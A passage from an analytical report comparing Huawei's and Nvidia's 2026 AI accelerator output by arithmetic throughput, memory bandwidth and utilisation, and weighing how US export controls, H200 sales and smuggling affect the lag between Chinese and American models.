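| Measure | peak FP8 performance | TPP | TPP |
| Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's | 3.8% | under 3% | 4–5% |

McGuire's high case and Epoch AI's estimate differ less in the ratio of Nvidia's computing power to Huawei's than in the totals, because McGuire's totals are higher for both companies. His high case gives Huawei 1.27 million H100-equivalents by TPP, 44% more than Epoch AI's estimate, and Nvidia about 32 million, 38% more. Part of the Nvidia difference comes from a higher chip count and part from the measure, since a B300 counts as 3.4 H100s by TPP, which uses its FP4 peak, and as 2.3 by FP8 performance. IFP's estimates also depend on the number format. Without exports or smuggling, IFP expected the United States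 to get 21 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if developers compute in FP8, and 49 times as much if they can use FP4.

The two forecasts also count different Huawei chips. McGuire expected 500,000 910Cs, close to Epoch AI's 430,000. Most of the remaining difference comes from the 950PR, which doesn't need scarce HBM and makes up half of Epoch AI's total. A report cited by TrendForce similarly gives 600,000 910Cs and 1.6 million Ascends in total.

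McGuire emphasises that Huawei's chips for 2026 have a lower TPP than the 910C, about 8,000 against 12,000, and suggests that Chinese factories may be struggling to make powerful chips. However, TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, which is 25% higher on the 950DT than on the 910C.

McGuire and Epoch AI both expect Nvidia's lead per chip to grow. McGuire projects that by 2027 Nvidia's best chip will have 17 times the peak performance of the best Ascend, and Epoch AI projects 17.5 times. McGuire therefore expects Huawei's share of output to fall to 1–2% in 2027, even though its production doubles. Shilov (2026) has since reported, in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, that Huawei's next chips will arrive several quarters early and that the 960PR will have twice the FP4 performance previously expected. McGuire had written that Huawei would have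 nothing better than the H200 until the end of 2027, and that now looks most of a year too late. But faster designs don't give Huawei more memory, so its total output will grow less than the new schedule suggests.

### The same comparison by memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is the better measure for decode. Epoch AI puts Huawei's total bandwidth in 2026 at 1.4% of Nvidia's, but this covers only the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. Calculating the figure for Huawei's full output takes three steps.

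1. **Huawei's total.** The 750,000 950PRs have 1.6 TB/s each, the 430,000 910Cs have 3.2 and the 320,000 950DTs have 4.0. That makes 1.20 + 1.38 + 1.28 = 3.86 million TB/s. Dividing by the H100's 3.35 TB/s gives 1.15 million H100-equivalents of bandwidth.
2. **Nvidia's total.** The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM have the bandwidth of 287,000 H100s. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's total at 71 times as much, which is about 20.4 million.
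3. **The share.** 1.15 ÷ 20.4 = 5.6%.

Nvidia's lead over Huawei is 18-fold by memory bandwidth and 26-fold by arithmetic throughput. The gap is smaller by bandwidth because Huawei's average chip has 77% of an H100's bandwidth but only 59% of its arithmetic throughput.

Several adjustments lower the 5.6% share. In Huawei's own test with DeepSeek-R1, the 910C produced 6% to 13% fewer decode tokens per TB/s than Nvidia's chips in comparable test runs, which would bring the effective share to about 5%. If none of the 950DTs with Chinese memory are finished in 2026, which seems possible given CXMT's delays, the share is 4.2%. If operators use the 950PRs only for prefill, as Huawei intended, the chips left for decode have 3.9% of Nvidia's bandwidth. This last figure understates Huawei's share, because Nvidia's total includes chips that will do prefill or training.

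### Adjusting for utilisation

The table applies several plausible combinations of MFU and productive time to Epoch AI's totals, as if each company's entire output went into training.

| Assumption | Huawei (million H100-equivalents) | Nvidia (million H100-equivalents) | Huawei's share | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak performance | 0.88 | 23 | 3.8% | 26 times |
| MFU of 35% on both sides | 0.31 | 8.1 | 3.8% | 26 times |
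| MFU of 30% and 40% | 0.26 | 9.2 | 2.9% | 35 times |
| The same, with productive time of 65% and 90% | 0.17 | 8.3 | 2.1% | 48 times |
| MFU of 15% and 35% | 0.13 | 8.1 | 1.6% | 61 times |

The row that assumes equal MFU is the most favourable to Huawei. It is consistent with the 34% that the Shenzhen team reached in post-training, which is close to DeepSeek's result on the H800. The last row applies one formula to both companies' best-documented runs, Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE and DeepSeek-V3. It probably understates Huawei's utilisation, because Huawei may have used a slower version of the 910B than the calculation assumes. The rows in between are the most likely.

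Huawei's effective compute output is between 1.6% and 5.6% of Nvidia's, depending on utilisation and bandwidth. This 3.5-fold range is wide enough to matter to a developer deciding which chips to buy, but even at the top of it, Nvidia's output is about 18 times as large. To deliver a tenth of Nvidia's training compute in 2026, Huawei's chips would need 2.6 times the utilisation of Nvidia's. If Nvidia's chips ran at 40% utilisation, Huawei's would have to run at more than 100%, which is impossible.

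### What Huawei and Nvidia leave out

Neither company's output equals its country's computing power. Nvidia sells its chips all over the world, so 23 million is too high for the United States, but American companies also use other chips. McGuire estimates that Google made about 3 million accelerators in 2025, with a total computing power 34% that of Nvidia's output. If American companies bought 60% of Nvidia's chips in 2026 and Google's output stayed at 34% of Nvidia's, those chips and Google's would together have 94% of the computing power of Nvidia's output, before counting AMD and others.

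Cambricon, China's largest chipmaker after Huawei, shipped about 142,000 accelerators in 2025, according to Cunningham. McGuire calculates that 300,000 of Cambricon's best chips would add 12% to Huawei's high-case output for that year. Including these additions on both sides would reduce the American lead in new chips from 26-fold to about 22-fold.

Older imports matter more, particularly for inference. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s, while Huawei made about 200,000 910Bs. If all million were H20s, their combined memory bandwidth would be 4.0 million TB/s, slightly more than that of all the chips Huawei will make in 2026. The H20s' arithmetic throughput would equal that of only 150,000 H100s, a sixth of Huawei's 2026 output. Counting only new chips therefore understates how much inference China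 can run.

Chinese developers also get Nvidia chips in ways that production figures don't cover. Until November 2026 they could freely rent them in data centres abroad. Smugglers bring in others. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on 3 December Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee that computers with its chips were reaching China this way. Huang did not accept that Nvidia had broken the rules. Blablová and Rahman estimate that tens of thousands of chips were smuggled in 2024, a small addition to the million that arrived legally.

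It is hard to tell which of these chips were used to train which models. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found that nearly every major developer used Nvidia hardware for training, but it found no indication of the training hardware for more than 40% of the models it examined.

The gap is smaller when measured by spending than by chip output. McGuire cites figures showing that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones, rising to nine times by 2027. McGuire says Chinese companies invest less because they can't get the chips to fill more data centres. They also get less for their money. A Huawei 950DT costs about $37,000 and an Nvidia B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the chips for a given amount of training cost seven to nine times as much from Huawei as from Nvidia.

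### Three million H200s

McGuire wrote just as President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, and calculated the effect of selling 3 million there in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. The 2026 sales would be about 9% of Nvidia's computing output that year. The table adds those 3 million chips to Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output.

| Measure | Huawei alone | Huawei and 3 million H200s |
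|---|---|---|
| Peak performance (million H100-equivalents) | 0.88 | 3.88 |
| Compared with Nvidia's output | 3.8% | 17% |
| Memory bandwidth (million H100-equivalents) | 1.15 | 5.45 |
| Compared with Nvidia's output | 5.6% | 27% |

According to McGuire, China would have got more computing power in one year than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI later forecast that Huawei would produce only about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it relied on Chinese HBM, which suggests that China would need even longer. McGuire also calculates that if Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance divided the chips equally, each could build a data centre with 750,000 H200s, nearly three times the size of xAI's Colossus, the largest operating at the time.

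IFP studied a range of export volumes and reached similar conclusions. It estimated that unrestricted sales would reduce the American advantage in new computing power from at least 21-fold to between 1.3-fold and 4.0-fold, or to between 2.1-fold and 6.7-fold if American developers made full use of FP4. It also estimated that a Chinese developer could use H200s to match an American training cluster at about 50% higher cost. Making H200s for China would use memory and packaging capacity that could otherwise go into Blackwell chips for American buyers, and the table does not account for this.

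The January 2026 rule makes the scenario very unlikely because it caps exports at half of American shipments. Nvidia would have had to ship 6 million H200s within the United States. By McGuire's own inputs, Nvidia made only about 3.2 million Hopper chips of all kinds in 2024 and 2025. Even if all of them had been H200s for American customers, the export limit would have been 1.6 million plus half of whatever Nvidia shipped within the United States in 2026.

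Actual deliveries seem to have been much lower still. If all 400,000 H200s that the Chinese government reportedly approved in January had arrived, they would have raised China's new supply from 3.8% to 5.6% of Nvidia's output measured by arithmetic performance, and from 5.6% to 8.5% measured by memory bandwidth. By late November, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times was describing Hopper shipments as halted (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

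### How far apart the models are

If computing power determined the quality of a country's models, the best Chinese models would be years behind. McGuire writes that the computation used in leading training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a 26-fold disadvantage would take 2.3 years to make up, and the range from 18-fold to 61-fold would take two to nearly three years.

The measured gap is much shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found when a public American model first matched the score of each major open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that combines many benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind by 3 December, with no newer Chinese model to replace it. Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind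 at its release, and DeepSeek-R1 130 days. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average lag of open models at about four months. American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the real lag is probably longer.

Comparisons in percentages are much less stable:

- Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).
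- In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3%.
- In early December, the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' main index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 28%, as 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, notes.
- On the index that Raschka used, from the same firm, the scores were 337 and 368, a gap of 8%.

Artificial Analysis revised its main index in late October, adding harder reasoning, real software engineering and more unpublished questions, so the gap of 25 percentage points doesn't mean that Chinese models fell that far behind in two months. The same Kimi model ranked fourth on the old version and twelfth on the new one. 祁, who works in the Chinese AI industry, thinks the new version is fairer because it tests the long and difficult tasks that now matter most. If that is right, the 3% and 6% figures made Chinese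 models look closer than they were.

### Do the controls preserve a lead?

McGuire and Epoch AI both conclude that export controls limit China's computing power. McGuire argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent and electricity, so computing power is the one advantage the United States can protect. The controls limit the number of chips Huawei can make, by restricting HBM and chipmaking equipment, and the performance of each chip, by keeping its manufacturer on an older process. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. It also estimates that if Huawei spent more than $40 billion to smuggle in ten times as much HBM as it could get at home in 2028, it would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

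This is the best-supported claim about quantities, since no plausible choice of measure or utilisation overturns it. It is less reliable for predicting how far Chinese models trail American ones. They lag by three or four months, far less than the two to three years that the difference in new chips implies. This is partly because Chinese developers still use Nvidia chips, bought earlier or rented abroad, and efficient designs let them do more with each chip. A single training run also needs only a small share of a country's chips. The shortage is clearer after a model is finished, as when Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions to K3.

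The lag may also be small partly because Chinese developers use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. American companies are now trying to stop rivals from doing this with their models. 祁 expects Chinese developers to depend more on their own computing power as a result, and argues that the American lead will grow further as AI systems do more of the work of improving AI. Both changes would make chips more important than they were in 2025.

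### Do they speed up substitution?

Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, defended sales abroad by telling the Senate committee that the United States is "best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology", and that Americans should get the best chips first and in the largest numbers. In 2025 Huang had described China as "right behind us". By this reasoning, a Chinese developer who can't buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei instead and helps to improve Huawei's software.

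Part of DeepSeek's public service has run on Huawei chips since the day V4 came out, according to Shan and colleagues, and Shan and Patel expect the company to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027. They say that in return for chips it can't otherwise get, DeepSeek provides the demanding workloads and engineering that Huawei lacks. Epoch AI thinks such cooperation could improve Huawei's software faster than one would expect from its datasheets, though it still considers that software years behind Nvidia's. Analysts quoted by Tao say that the halt in H200 shipments will push more Chinese companies towards domestic chips for inference.

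But the controls are only one cause. The Chinese government discouraged purchases of the H20 while the United States was allowing them, and IFP expects the government to keep reserving part of the market for domestic chips whatever the United States sells. Huawei also can't make many more Ascends while HBM is short, so in 2026 the extra demand raised prices instead. The argument is therefore stronger for software, which improves with every large customer, than for the number of chips.

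McGuire had predicted that China was refusing the H20 as a negotiating tactic to get better chips. China's mixed treatment of the H200 only partly fits this, since a government that only wanted better chips would have let all the H200s in.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls are based on a misunderstanding of how AI develops. According to the paper, they treat chips as a permanent chokepoint, although developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms, and a country can gain more from spreading AI through its economy than from having the best model. It also argues that the controls are too easy to evade. Its main evidence is DeepSeek's results, and the short lag between American and Chinese models also supports its argument.

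The argument has two weaknesses. American developers can use the same algorithms on far more chips. And two of the measures Chatham House recommends, limits based on training compute and checks on who uses advanced systems through the cloud, work only if governments can control access to computing power. The point about spreading AI is stronger, because serving many people at low cost depends largely on memory bandwidth, where China is less far behind. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst quoted by Tao, similarly argues that the gap between the best models could last for quite some time because large training clusters are so expensive, but that China could match or beat the United States in making useful models cheap.

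### Do they only raise cost and delay?

Cunningham concludes that the export controls slow Chinese developers and raise their costs, but increasingly affect how they build models rather than whether they can. The main evidence is LongCat-2.0, which Meituan trained on domestic chips, although it performs below the leading models.

The cost can be put in numbers. For a training run the size of K3's, Cunningham estimates that a developer would need:

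- about 81,000 950DTs to finish in 30 days
- 50,000 to finish in 49 days
- 27,000 to finish in 90 days

The whole programme, including experiments and post-training, would occupy 50,000 to 100,000 chips of the 950 series for much of a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 320,000 950DTs in 2026. One programme would use 16% to 31% of them, and three to six would use them all, leaving none for inference. China can therefore train models of this size on its own chips, but only a few at a time, so someone has to decide which companies get the chips.

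This reading fits the current gap best, because Chinese models arrive a few months late and their developers run short of chips once users arrive. It is less certain to hold for the next generation. K3's training run took about a quarter of the 10²⁶ operations that a 2023 American executive order set as a threshold, which many people still use to define a frontier model. If leading runs keep growing 4.2-fold a year, a model in the same relative position two years later would need nearly 18 times as many operations as K3. That run would take more than two years on 50,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips. Better algorithms and Huawei's newer chips would shorten this, but Huawei's chip output would also have to grow much faster than its memory suppliers now plan for.

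Most forecasters expect the gap to widen in 2027. Tao cites a CNBC report that restrictions on Nvidia chips and on distillation could widen it through the year, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts it at up to nine months. A nine-month gap would be about three times the lag that Raschka measured in December 2026, but less than half the lag that the difference in chip output would imply.
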